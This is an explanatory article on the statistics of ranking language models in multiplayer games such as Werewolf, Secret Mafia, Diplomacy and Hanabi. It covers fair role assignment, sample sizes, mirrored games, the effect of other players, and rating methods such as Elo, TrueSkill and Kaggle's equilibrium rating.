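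In Diplomacy, a player's country decides where it starts and who its neighbours are. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) explains that a power can build new units only in its original supply centres, and only in those that it still controls and that are empty. Germany's are Berlin, Kiel and Munich, in the middle of the map, so its new units always appear close to several rivals. A power that loses all its original centres cannot build new units, even if it has conquered other centres.

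In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games between copies of CICERO, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, 14 times the estimated benefit of sending useful messages. In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, where each centre is worth a point, the top five models are within 2.2 points of one another. France's advantage may differ for those models, but assigning countries at random could easily have changed their order. Duffy and colleagues avoided this by having every model play France, although a model that plays France well may play Austria poorly.

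Every's league could not give its 18 models equal chances. It would have needed 18 seven-player games for each model to play each country once, and Firstpost counted only 15. A baseline win rate for each country would help, since a model that wins 20% of its games with a weak country may deserve more credit than one that wins 20% with a strong one. The roughly 40,000 human games that Meta used to train CICERO could supply these baselines.

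### How many games are enough?

Even with perfectly fair roles and seats, luck can make one model look better than another. In Foaster's tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 of its 60 games and Gemini 2.5 Flash won 31. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of games won and n is the number of games. It gives 51% to 76% for Pro and 39% to 64% for Flash, so the intervals overlap by 13 points. Overlapping intervals do not always mean that a difference is due to chance, so it is safer to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Pro's lead is 12 points, with an interval from about 6 points behind to 29 points ahead. Pro is probably the better player, but 60 games each cannot establish it.

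Researchers can also calculate in advance how many games they need. They usually accept a 5% chance of mistaking luck for skill and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The number of games then depends on how far the model's true win rate is from 50%.

| True win rate | Games needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

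Halving the difference in win rate to be detected roughly quadruples the number of games needed. Foaster's 60 games per model are enough to detect a true win rate of about 68% or more, and only GPT-5 did better than that. The table also assumes that 50% is a known standard. Comparing two models takes more games because both win rates have to be measured. Showing that a model with a true win rate of 55% is better than one with a true win rate of 50% takes about 1,560 games from each.

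Comparing more models in a tournament makes false positives more likely. Seven models make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. It also takes far more games to tell two models apart when they are close in skill. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave every pair the same number of games, and suggest that future tournaments give more games to the pairs whose order is still in doubt.

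### Mirrored games

Evaluators can offset an unfair setup with mirrored games, in which two models play the same setup twice, swapping sides in between, so any advantage of one side helps each model once. Kaggle does this with heads-up (two-player) poker. The same two models play each series of 100 deals twice, with the seats and cards swapped the second time, so neither can win just by being dealt better hands.

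Clocktower Radio, a website where language models play Blood on the Clocktower, uses the same method for social deduction. In each eight-player game, one model plays all the good characters and another plays all the evil ones. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, the models then swap teams and play a second game with the same roles. The program also shuffles the turn order at the start of each phase, because some positions may be better than others.

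The good side wins about 60% of games on the site. Two equally good models would therefore each expect to win 60% of their games as the good side and 40% as the evil side, or an average of one win per mirrored match. Without mirroring, a model that happened to play the good side more often would look stronger than it was.

Mirroring removes the advantage of a side but leaves most of the luck. If the good side wins 60% of the time, one of two equal models will still win both games of a mirrored match 48% of the time, so a single 2–0 result is weak evidence that the winner is better. Mirroring reduces the number of games needed by only about 4% if the two games have nothing but the side in common. The reduction is larger when the setup matters more, as in poker, where a run of good cards can decide a whole session.

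The first versions of the mirror were also imperfect. According to Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026), the two games of a match have shared a random seed only since 17 April 2026. Before 15 April, the Drunk, a good player who wrongly believes they have another role, could have a different false role in each game. The site fits its ratings to all match outcomes, so the ratings presumably include some matches from before these changes.

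Kimi K2.6 once led Clocktower Radio's rankings with a rating of 1747 ± 105 after 34 matches, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro was second with 1743 ± 101 after 26. A four-point lead is too small to be meaningful with margins this large. On the usual Elo scale, even a 100-point lead corresponds to only a 64% chance of winning. After more games, the two models had swapped places and both ratings had fallen. Kimi K2.6's win rate had dropped from 76% to 69% as the good side and from 74% to 62% as the evil side. It may have faced harder opponents in the later matches, but a model that leads a table after a few matches has usually had some luck as well as skill.

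By then the margins of error had shrunk to about 70 points. The top eight models were still within 71 points of each other, so their order was uncertain, although the leader was clearly ahead of the lower half of the table. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of matches, so reducing them to 25 points would take roughly 400 to 600 matches per model.

Mirrored games suit contests between two models, which can simply swap sides. When several different models share a table, evaluators have to rotate them through the seats and roles instead. MindGames has published such a schedule for testing a new system at Secret Mafia against fixed opponents. The system plays 96 games, spread evenly over the seats, and gets each role as often as it would in the normal game. Its overall win rate then has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. But it plays the Detective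 in only 16 of the games, so the margin for that role is about 25 points.

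## How much does a score depend on the other players?

Mirrored games and balanced schedules give every model a fair share of roles and seats, but its score still depends on the other players. In a single game, a model's teammates and opponents affect whether it wins. Over a tournament, its average depends on which models entered. Copies of one model may also play differently together than with other models, so a result from self-play may not hold in cross-play.

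### Replacing one side

An evaluator can measure the effect of opponents by keeping one side of a game the same and replacing the other. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) tests a model trained to play the village side of Werewolf in 100 games against each of several models playing the werewolves. The village won 72% of games against Kimi K2.5 and 96% against Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The margins of error are about nine and four points, so the gap is too large to attribute to luck.

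Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, studied the same effect in a game small enough to describe with a formula. Mini-Mafia has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso always kills a villager at random and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote in secret. The detective knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso denies it, and the surviving villager has to decide whom to believe. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, Costa and Vicente propose that

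ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is how well the mafioso's model deceives, d is how well the detective's model gets the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager's model responds to the difference between m and d. If m equals d, or if v is zero, the villager does no better than chance and p is 50%.

Because v multiplies the difference, the villager determines how much the mafioso's skill matters. Suppose one mafioso is as good as the detective and another is better by one unit. With v = 1, they win 50% and 73% of their games. With v = 0.2, they win 50% and 55%, and it would take many hundreds of games to tell them apart. The models in the experiment differed this much as villagers. Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, so a mafioso facing Claude Sonnet 4 would win about half its games however well it lied.

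Costa and Vicente tested 140 line-ups drawn from ten models, with 100 games each. They repeatedly fitted the formula to 112 line-ups and predicted the other 28. The predictions typically missed by about 9 percentage points, while always guessing 50% would have missed by about 18. Chance alone causes a typical miss of up to 5 points in a sample of 100 games, so this is a good result for such a simple formula. However, one model played at least two of the three surviving roles in every line-up, so the experiment included none of the 720 line-ups, out of 1,000 possible, that have three different models. It therefore doesn't show whether the formula works for the mixed line-ups that tournaments such as Kaggle's use.

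A change of partner can also reverse how a model behaves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes large models that always cooperated with copies of themselves and with other large models. When paired with a model of 8 billion parameters that usually defected, the large models started defecting too. There were only ten runs of each pairing, but the self-play results alone would have made these models look reliably cooperative.

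The effect of other players is milder in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between. Earlier programs that learned Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves did much worse with unfamiliar partners, probably because they had developed private conventions. Language models may avoid this problem because they all learned from human writing, although the experiment covered only one pair of models.

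### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play can give a misleading picture of a model's skill in Werewolf. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) compared ten models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba at 22 games. In the main tournament, each team was made up of a single model and faced a team made up of a different model. Each pair of models played the same number of games in each arrangement of sides. The study also included separate self-play games.

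GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games in the tournament but only 37% in self-play. In self-play they faced GPT-5-mini's own villagers, who won 96% of their tournament games. The werewolves did worse because the village was much better, not because they lied less well. The table shows five of the ten models, with voting figures from the tournament.

| Model | Werewolves' win rate in self-play | Village votes that named a werewolf | Werewolf votes against their own partner |
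|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 37% | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 76% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 90% | 59% | 13% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58% | 16% | 36% |

A model's win rate in self-play reflects the difference between its skills on the two sides, so a model that is good at both can get the same result as one that is bad at both. Ranking the ten models as werewolves by their self-play win rates would put Gemma3-12B first and GPT-5-mini last. Qwen3-1.7B's villagers were worse than random voters, yet its werewolves won only 58% of the time, probably because they often voted against each other.

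These figures also support the doubt about Kaggle's rules, which the team balanced using one model's self-play. Under the same rules, werewolves won between 37% and 90% of games, depending on the model.

Self-play is more useful when one side is kept unchanged as a baseline. He et al. had GPT-5-mini write a strategy playbook after reading ten of its own Werewolf games. GPT-5-mini then played both sides, but only the werewolves had the playbook. Their win rate rose from 37% to 67% over 60 games. Everything else was the same, so the playbook almost certainly caused the rise. But the researchers didn't test it against other models, so it may only help werewolves beat GPT-5-mini's villagers.

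Games played with another playbook, which GPT-5-mini wrote from the rules alone, show a drawback of seating similar players together. The playbook recommended "probe votes", in which a player announces a vote against somebody to see who defends them. Both werewolves followed this advice and called for probe votes on the first day in 95% of games, which made them conspicuous. The villagers cast 82% of their votes against the werewolves, whose win rate fell to 18%. Foaster's two GPT-oss werewolves also gave themselves away with matching speeches, though they had no playbook.

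Self-play can also be a poor way to train a model. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) compared self-play with training a whole team and with training one player alongside unchanging teammates, against a fixed, stronger opponent. All three methods at first raised the win rate on the training games from about 57% to about 68%. On new games, the single player with unchanging teammates did best. The self-play model won 42.8% of the new games after 40 training steps, but near step 90 it broke down and wrote until it hit the length limit. The paper didn't test the models with new partners, so the comparison doesn't show which method would produce the best teammate for unfamiliar players.

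### Who entered the tournament

A model's average win rate can change when other models join, even if no model changes how it plays. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If every pair plays the same number of games, all three average 50%. If two more copies of B join and the three Bs split their games with one another evenly, A's average rises to 65%, C's falls to 35% and B's stays at 50%.

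| Model | Average against the two original rivals | Average after two copies of B join |
|---|---|---|
| A | (80% + 20%) / 2 = 50% | (3 × 80% + 20%) / 4 = 65% |
| B | (20% + 80%) / 2 = 50% | (20% + 80% + 2 × 50%) / 4 = 50% |
| C | (80% + 20%) / 2 = 50% | (80% + 3 × 20%) / 4 = 35% |

A now appears far better than C, although C still beats A four times out of five. Unlike some rating methods, an average win rate is not designed to resist duplicates.

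Cycles this strong may be rare, since Kaggle's full set of Werewolf games contained none, but near-duplicate players are common. In the MindGames competition, eight of the ten highest-rated entries in the larger-model division of Secret Mafia came from four teams, each with two versions of its system. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, one team supplied seven of the top ten entries, some of which differed only in a randomness setting.

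Weak players can distort a ranking too. In the first stage of MindGames, the organisers kept baseline players permanently online so that nobody had to wait for a game. Some entrants inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating these weak players.

A rating such as Elo should partly correct for this, because it gives less credit for beating weak opponents. He and colleagues tested the correction by recalculating each model's rating from only its games against the top three, the middle four or the bottom three models. The ratings moved by 8 points on average, while the best and worst models were 200 points apart. This is good evidence that opponents' strength had little effect on the ratings in that tournament. But the ratings combined 18 games, so opposite effects in different games could have cancelled out. The test also can't show how much a model depends on its teammates, because in the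 team games its teammates were always copies of itself.

### MindGames and the players who broke the rules

In the 2025 MindGames competition, many players lost because they made invalid moves, which made it hard to tell how well the others had played. The 76 teams submitted 944 agents, each a language model plus any prompts, memory or code the team added. One track used only Secret Mafia, and the other combined Colonel Blotto, Codenames and a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Each track had an Efficient division for open models of up to 9 billion parameters and an Unlimited division for anything else.

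Teams could enter and revise their agents on an open ladder from July to October. For the final stage, from 24 October to 10 November, the organisers froze the submissions, reset the ratings and required each agent to play at least 50 games of Secret Mafia. The Efficient agents played one another over three days, while the Unlimited agents played over two weekends with baseline agents whose ratings stayed fixed.

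Of the 882 games of Secret Mafia in the final stage, 444 (50.3%) contained at least one error. In 399 games the error was an invalid move, and in the other 45 a player tried to protect somebody who was already dead. The program silently corrected errors by the Doctor or the Detective. A player who cast two invalid votes in a row forfeited, but *MINDGAMES*, the organisers' May 2026 paper, says in one place that a forfeit ended the game and in another that it removed only that player.

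The results for the five highest-rated Efficient agents show how much of this they had to play through.

| Team | Rating | Games | Win rate | Games in which it made an error | Games in which another player did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 27.2 | 130 | 73.1% | 4 | 129 |
| Tungsten | 23.8 | 132 | 64.4% | 10 | 131 |
| Odyssean | 18.4 | 106 | 46.2% | 0 | 105 |
| Phoebus | 12.5 | 122 | 48.4% | 11 | 121 |
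| Order of the Phoenix | 6.1 | 132 | 13.6% | 111 | 92 |

RLGaming's agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, and other players made errors in 129. The organisers call those players opponents, but their data files list every other player in a game as an opponent, so the count probably includes teammates.

An agent can rank highly because other players make invalid moves or forfeit, rather than because it plays better. The organisers call this an error-survival confound. Games that ended early because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, so players had little chance to deceive or deduce anything.

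#### How far can reliability alone carry an agent?

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that every game ends when somebody forfeits, that the forfeit costs that player's side the game, and that one agent never forfeits. The player who does is equally likely to be any of the other five. The reliable agent is mafia a third of the time, and then four of the other five players are its opponents. Otherwise it is on the village side, and two of the five are its opponents. Its chance of winning is

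1/3 × 4/5 + 2/3 × 2/5 = 8/15, or about 53%

An agent that always forfeits would win nothing, so it would rank far below the other agent even though neither had made a clever move.

But 53% is well short of RLGaming's 73.1%, so RLGaming's agent probably also played better. Odyssean's agent made no errors at all and still won only 46.2% of its games. Errors therefore explain Order of the Phoenix's poor result much better than they explain the order of the top four. The organisers go further, saying that error survival dominated the Secret Mafia rankings. They are right that many games contained hardly any play, since up to 65 of RLGaming's 130 involved a forfeit. The rankings may still reflect skill to some extent, but the evidence for it comes from fewer games than the totals suggest.

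#### Do the error figures fit together?

Half of all games contained an error, but the top agents saw one in nearly every game, probably because errors were much more common in the Efficient division. Its seven ranked agents filled 798 seats, or about 133 six-player games. The top five agents each had exactly one game without errors, so roughly 132 of the 133 games probably contained one. For the overall rate to be the published 50.3%, about 312 of the other 749 games, or 42%, must have contained errors.

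Order of the Phoenix's agent could have caused most of this by itself. It made errors in 111 of its 132 games, and the division was so small that no other agent could avoid playing it for long. The organisers don't publish error rates by division, so this explanation is an inference. The overall figure might also use a narrower definition of error than the figures for individual agents.

#### Warning signs

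The organisers suggest two warning signs for other tournaments: more than about 30% of games contain an error, and games that end in failure typically last less than half as long as expected. When both are present, they suggest treating the ranking as a measure of how well agents survive others' failures. Secret Mafia shows both signs. Codenames had errors in 38.6% of games, and the organisers think its rankings reflect a mixture of skill and error avoidance.

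These signs are easy to check, but the organisers chose the thresholds after seeing the same four games they sort with them. An error rate also depends on what the harness counts as an error. The Prisoner's Dilemma had no recorded errors because the program replaced every invalid answer with "cooperate", so an agent that kept failing to answer would have looked both reliable and cooperative.

#### Rating and reward

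The final ranking used TrueSkill, which estimates each player's skill and adjusts the estimate more after a surprising result. The organisers compared it with total reward, the sum of an agent's wins and losses. They report that the Efficient agents had positive ratings but total rewards near zero, while the Unlimited agents had higher rewards and lower ratings. They suggest that opponents' failures inflated the Efficient agents' ratings.

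The published win rates don't fully support this account. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, RLGaming's Efficient agent finished with about +60. The best Unlimited agent, from Phoebus, won 82.7% of 52 games and finished with about +34. Its rating of 13.9 can't be compared with RLGaming's 27.2 because the two divisions had separate pools.

The two measures disagree within the Unlimited division. One agent from the team Awu won 77.4% of its 53 games, the third-best rate among the ten highest-rated agents, but ranked eighth with a rating of −0.1. It may have had weaker opponents or stronger teammates than the agents above it. TrueSkill accounts for both, and total reward doesn't. That is a good reason to use a rating, but only if the other players' ratings are accurate.

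### What can evaluators do about it?

The fixed opponents in the MindGames test schedule come from MG-Ref, a frozen reference pool that the organisers have released. For Secret Mafia, it contains the four highest-rated Efficient agents. They forfeited in at most 9% of their games, compared with 33% for Order of the Phoenix. Their ratings never change, and the program repeats the same schedule and random seeds for every newcomer. Two teams that test their agents a year apart therefore face the same opponents, and nobody can improve an agent's score by entering copies of a player it beats.

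A frozen pool makes scores comparable, but they still depend on the players chosen for it. The newcomer and the four reference agents make only five players for six seats, so one reference agent has to appear twice in every game. The organisers recommend more than 15 active agents for stable ratings, and call a Secret Mafia score from MG-Ref a local estimate. All four reference agents are small models from 2025. Two much stronger models might both beat them nearly every time, in which case their scores would give little indication of which is better. Developers can also train against a public pool. RLGaming found that its own Colonel Blotto agents had learned to counter particular opponents' habits instead of playing well in general.

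Published seat assignments let outsiders check for these problems. The MindGames data records which agent held each seat, what each player saw and did, and who won. A researcher could use it to remove games with errors or to compare an agent's results with different teammates. But the organisers discarded games in which a player ran out of time, so a slow agent may look more reliable than it was. The data also has no separate records for players who died before acting.

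Evaluators can also hide the models' names, so that no player can trust or target another because of its reputation. In Secret Mafia, players know each other only by number, which seems sensible. Costa and Vicente used human names, and even these had a small effect. Players called Bob did 2.2 points better than players called Diana. Hiding names doesn't hide a model's writing style, though, and style alone seemed to reveal teams in Bailis and colleagues' tournament.

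## How is a team result turned into a rating for one model?

The result of a Werewolf game is which side won, and evaluators have to turn thousands of these results into a rating for each model. The usual methods come from chess, in which each player competes alone.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry

For a game between two players, Elo uses the same formula as the Among Us ratings, but with the opponent's rating in place of the crew's average. A draw counts as half a win. The factor of 32, called K, sets how far a rating moves after each game, and evaluators can change it. In Kaggle's chess tournament, for example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview is rated 1325 and o3 is rated 1009, so Gemini's expected score against o3 is 0.86. With K = 32, Gemini would gain about 4 points for a win and lose about 28 for a defeat, and o3's rating would move by the same amount in the opposite direction.

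The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve in another form. Each player has a strength s, and player i beats player j with probability

s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Bradley-Terry and Elo use the same formula for the chance of winning if a player's strength s is set to 10^(R/400), where R is the player's Elo rating. Elo changes the ratings after every game, so the order of the games matters. Bradley-Terry instead uses all the results at once to find the strengths that make them most likely. If A wins 30 of 40 games against B and neither plays anyone else, A's strength is three times B's, a gap of 191 Elo points.

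Game results determine only the gaps between ratings. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fit Bradley-Terry to Kaggle's chess games, they therefore set the lowest-rated model to zero. A rating of 1492 in one tournament can't be compared with a rating of 1492 in another.

Both methods give each player a single number that is meant to predict results against every opponent. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that Elo covers only symmetric two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Chess comes close to this if each model plays White and Black equally often.

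Werewolf has eight players, and its two sides differ in size, knowledge and odds of winning. Each of the two werewolves faces six other players, so a game produces 12 pairs of opponents, but a single result decides all 12. Counting them as 12 separate games would greatly overstate the certainty of the ratings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole games when they calculate their margins of error.

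Teammates and luck also shrink the rating gaps between models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads GPT-5 mini by 800 Elo points in Kaggle's chess and by 151 in an Elo rating of Kaggle's Werewolf games. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning 99% and 70% of the time.

### Rating the members of a team

A simple way to adapt Elo is to treat each team as one player, rated at the average of its members, and to give every member the same rating change after the game. Suppose werewolves rated 1600 and 1400 beat six villagers. If both teams average 1500 and K = 32, each werewolf gains 16 points, even if one of them did all the talking. The weaker werewolf will probably lose those points later, when it plays with other partners. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Among Us ratings leave out the impostor's partner, so an impostor gets too much credit for winning beside a strong partner.

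TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox, also records how uncertain each rating is, describing a player's skill by a mean and a standard deviation. In each game, a player's performance is their skill plus some random variation, and a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. When a team wins, each member's mean rises in proportion to the square of their standard deviation. The mean of a newcomer with a standard deviation of 8 therefore rises 16 times as much as that of a veteran teammate with a standard deviation of 2. OpenSkill is an open-source system of the same kind.

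The rating system divides credit between teammates based only on how much it knew about each player beforehand. This is sensible, because a surprising win beside a well-known partner is probably better evidence of the newcomer's skill than of the partner's. But nothing that either player said or did in the game affects the division. Adding up players' skills also works poorly when teams differ in size. If all eight Werewolf players are equally skilled, the six villagers' total is three times that of the two werewolves, and the formula predicts that the village will almost always win. Evaluators have to use average skill instead or add an adjustment for each side.

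A game with many players is easier to rate if nobody shares a win. Murphy (2026) had 49 models play 999 games of Agent Island, in which agents cooperate and compete but only one can win. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such games by making each player's chance of winning equal to its share of the players' total strength. Three players with strengths 3, 1 and 1 would win 60%, 20% and 20% of their games. GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated skill of 5.64, and the runner-up had 3.10. If these figures are natural logarithms of strength, as is usual, GPT-5.5 is about 13 times as likely as the runner-up to win a game they both play.

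### A rating for each side

Foaster doesn't have to divide credit among teammates, because one model plays a whole side and each game is in effect a contest between two players. It rates each model separately as werewolf and as villager, so a game between GPT-5's werewolves and Gemini 2.5 Pro's villagers changes only GPT-5's werewolf rating (1508 at the end) and Gemini's villager rating (1360). Those final ratings imply a 70% chance that GPT-5 wins.

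The village's advantage of about 100 points gives an average village roughly a 64% chance of beating an average pair of werewolves, so it is fairer to compare a model with the average for the same side. GPT-5 is 357 points above average as a werewolf and 227 above as a villager. Kimi K2 is 17 points above average as a werewolf and 158 below as a villager. That gap of 175 points is much wider than the 77 points between its raw ratings of 1168 and 1091.

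The overall rating is the plain average of a model's ratings on the two sides (1492 for GPT-5, from 1508 and 1476), although a player dealt a random role in a six-player game would be a werewolf only a third of the time. Weighting the two ratings by how often a player gets each role would not change the order of the seven models. A more serious limitation is that every team was made up of copies of one model, so the ratings don't show how well GPT-5 would play alongside a model that plays differently.

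### Kaggle's equilibrium rating

Kaggle mixes models on the same side, so it can't treat each side as one player. Its rating builds on a method that Liu, Gemp and colleagues designed for rankings such as Chatbot Arena in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). In such rankings, a model's Elo rating is an average over whatever prompts users send, so it depends on how common each kind of prompt is.

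Liu and colleagues tested whether copies of prompts change a ranking. They ranked 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini started in first place. After 250 copies it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in their own ranking even after 500. A Gemini model judged the answers, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the rankings as objective. This matters less here, because the experiment does not test whether the ranking is correct.

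#### A game about the results

Liu and colleagues turn evaluation into a game between three imaginary players. One chooses a prompt and the other two each choose a model. Kaggle's version uses roles instead of prompts. Let v(m, r) be the share of its games in role r that model m won. If the role player chooses role r and the two model players choose models a and b, the payoffs are

Player A: v(a, r) − v(b, r)

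Player B: v(b, r) − v(a, r)

Role player: |v(a, r) − v(b, r)|

Each model player tries to pick a model that does better in the chosen role than the other model player's pick, and the role player tries to pick the role in which the two models differ most. The calculation uses a table of 32 win rates, for eight models in four roles, and requires no new games of Werewolf.

Kaggle uses a correlated equilibrium, which works as though a mediator drew a role and two models at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and privately told each player what to choose. The probabilities are in equilibrium when no player can gain by ignoring its advice while the others follow theirs. Many equilibria may exist, so Kaggle takes the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow.

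Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rate a model by its average payoff when its opponent and role are drawn from an equilibrium. They rejected the better-known Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently, because it might settle on the single role that separates models most, and chance results in that role would decide the ranking.

#### A worked example

Suppose there are three models and only two roles.

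| Model | Win rate as werewolf | Win rate as villager | Behind X as werewolf | Behind X as villager | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 40% | 55% | 10 points | 5 points | −7.5% |
| Z | 30% | 58% | 20 points | 2 points | −11% |

X is best in both roles, so both model players choose it in equilibrium. The role player then gets a payoff of zero from either role, and the maximum-entropy rule gives each role a probability of one half. Each model's rating is therefore its average shortfall from X across the two roles, which is 7.5 points for Y and 11 for Z.

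X scores exactly zero because it is compared with itself. When no model leads in every role, the best models still cannot score above zero. If a model gained on average against the equilibrium, a player would do better by switching to it, so the state would not be an equilibrium. Marris and colleagues prove the same upper limit for a related rating. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rating of 0.10% is slightly above the limit, presumably because the software finds the equilibrium only approximately.

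Liu and colleagues also show how to split a rating into parts. In Kaggle's game, each role contributes its probability multiplied by the model's payoff in that role minus the payoff at equilibrium. Y's werewolf games contribute −5 to its rating and its villager games contribute −2.5. For Z, the contributions are −10 and −1, so Z's weakness is almost entirely as a werewolf. The parts always add up to the total, so Gemini 3 Flash Preview's negative rating means that at least one of its four roles made a negative contribution.

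The example also shows a weakness in Kaggle's version. Liu and colleagues penalise one model player for choosing the same model as the other, because otherwise both might settle on one model and leave the prompt player with no reason to prefer any prompt. Kaggle's payoffs include no such penalty. If Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads in every role, an exact equilibrium compares the other models only with Gemini and weights the four roles equally, so the role player does not pick out the most revealing roles.

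#### Allowing for noise

Kaggle adjusts the win rates for uncertainty before solving the game. It treats each win rate as a normal distribution and calculates the probability that a value sampled from model A's distribution is higher than one sampled from model B's, so noisy differences should count for less.

However, the published formula uses the standard deviation of a single game, √(v(1 − v)), which doesn't shrink as the number of games grows. With win rates of 60% and 50%, A comes out ahead of B with a probability of only about 56%. If Kaggle had used the uncertainty of an average over 4,000 games, the probability would be almost 100%. If the software follows the published formula, the adjustment shrinks well-established differences as much as doubtful ones, so the ratings are smaller than the underlying gaps in win rate. A rating of −5% then doesn't mean that a model wins five fewer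 games in every hundred.

#### Duplicate models

A method is clone-invariant if adding a copy of a model leaves every rating unchanged. In the worked example, adding a copy of Y or Z changes no ratings, because neither model player would choose the copy. A copy of X would share X's place in the equilibrium, but the payoffs would stay the same because X and its copy have the same win rates.

Copies can matter when several models share the lead. Maximum entropy spreads probability evenly over the options, so two options get one half each. If the second option is copied, each of the three gets one third, and the two copies together get two thirds. Liu and colleagues show that this can change the equilibrium and the ratings, and Marris and colleagues give a similar warning. Liu and colleagues solve the problem with affinity entropy, which treats options with identical payoffs as one, so the two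 copies would share one half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention only maximum entropy, so copies may affect the Werewolf ratings unless the software uses the corrected version or one model leads in every role.

Neither version corrects for copies of a model that play in the games, because those copies change the win rates used in the calculation. Suppose model P wins 70% of its games as a werewolf against weak villages and 40% against strong ones, while model Q wins 55% and 50%. If half the villages are weak, P leads by 55% to 52.5%. If someone enters several copies of a strong model, so that only one village in five is weak, Q leads by 51% to 46%. The original method of Liu and colleagues is less affected because it directly compares two models' answers to the same prompt, whereas Kaggle compares two averages, each taken over a particular mix of teammates and opponents.

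### Checking the ranking with votes

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues checked their ranking with methods from voting theory, treating the models as candidates and the games as voters. Whenever one model wins a game that another loses, the first gets a vote over the second. They count the votes for each pair of models and draw an arrow from the model with more votes to the one with fewer.

A cycle of arrows would be a problem for Elo. If the cycle were evenly balanced, Elo would give all its models the same rating and predict 50% for every game between them. The full set of games contains no cycle, and 1,000 random samples of the same size averaged 0.047 cycles each, so at most about one sample in 20 contained one.

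With no cycles, the Ranked Pairs method gives the top rank to the model that no other model beats, removes that model, and repeats. The Copeland score gives a model one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie. The table shows both results and an Elo rating calculated from the same votes.

| Model | Elo (95% interval) | Copeland score | Ranked Pairs place (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
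| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 151 (144–160) | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 124 (116–132) | 6 | 2 (2–3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 (115–130) | 5 | 3 (2–4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 (103–119) | 4 | 4 (3–4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 (89–105) | 3 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50 (43–59) | 2 | 6 (6–7) |
| Grok 4 | 39 (33–48) | 1 | 7 (6–7) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The order matches the equilibrium rating, and only second to fourth and sixth to seventh place are in doubt. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the formula. However, all four methods use the same games, so their agreement can't show whether the order would hold if different models played. The votes also combine all the roles, so cycles within one role could cancel out. The absence of cycles supports ranking the models in order, but it doesn't establish that the size of the gaps between them predicts results correctly.

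Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also compared the equilibrium rating with a team version of Elo and with OpenSkill on all 31,472 games. The three methods again ranked the models in a similar order. The authors prefer the equilibrium rating because, they report, it had narrower margins of error and separated the strongest models better.

Part of that advantage comes from how the rating works. An equilibrium rating holds the best model near zero whatever the data, just as GPT-5 mini has no margin of error in the Elo column because its rating is fixed at zero. As a share of the gap between first and last place, the equilibrium rating's interval is about 3% wide for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 33% wide for GPT-5 mini, while the Elo intervals in the table are about 10% wide.

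Neither rating is clearly better at telling models apart. The equilibrium rating separates Claude Opus 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose Elo intervals overlap slightly. Elo separates GPT-5 mini from Grok 4, but the equilibrium rating doesn't. The stronger argument for the equilibrium rating is that it compares models within the same role, so it isn't distorted when a model happens to draw harder roles more often.

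### Who gets the credit within a team?

Every method here starts from the fact that all members of a side win or lose together. With enough games and constantly changing teammates, an evaluator can estimate how much a side's chances of winning improve when a particular model takes one of its seats. The estimate is useful, but it doesn't show what the model did to help.

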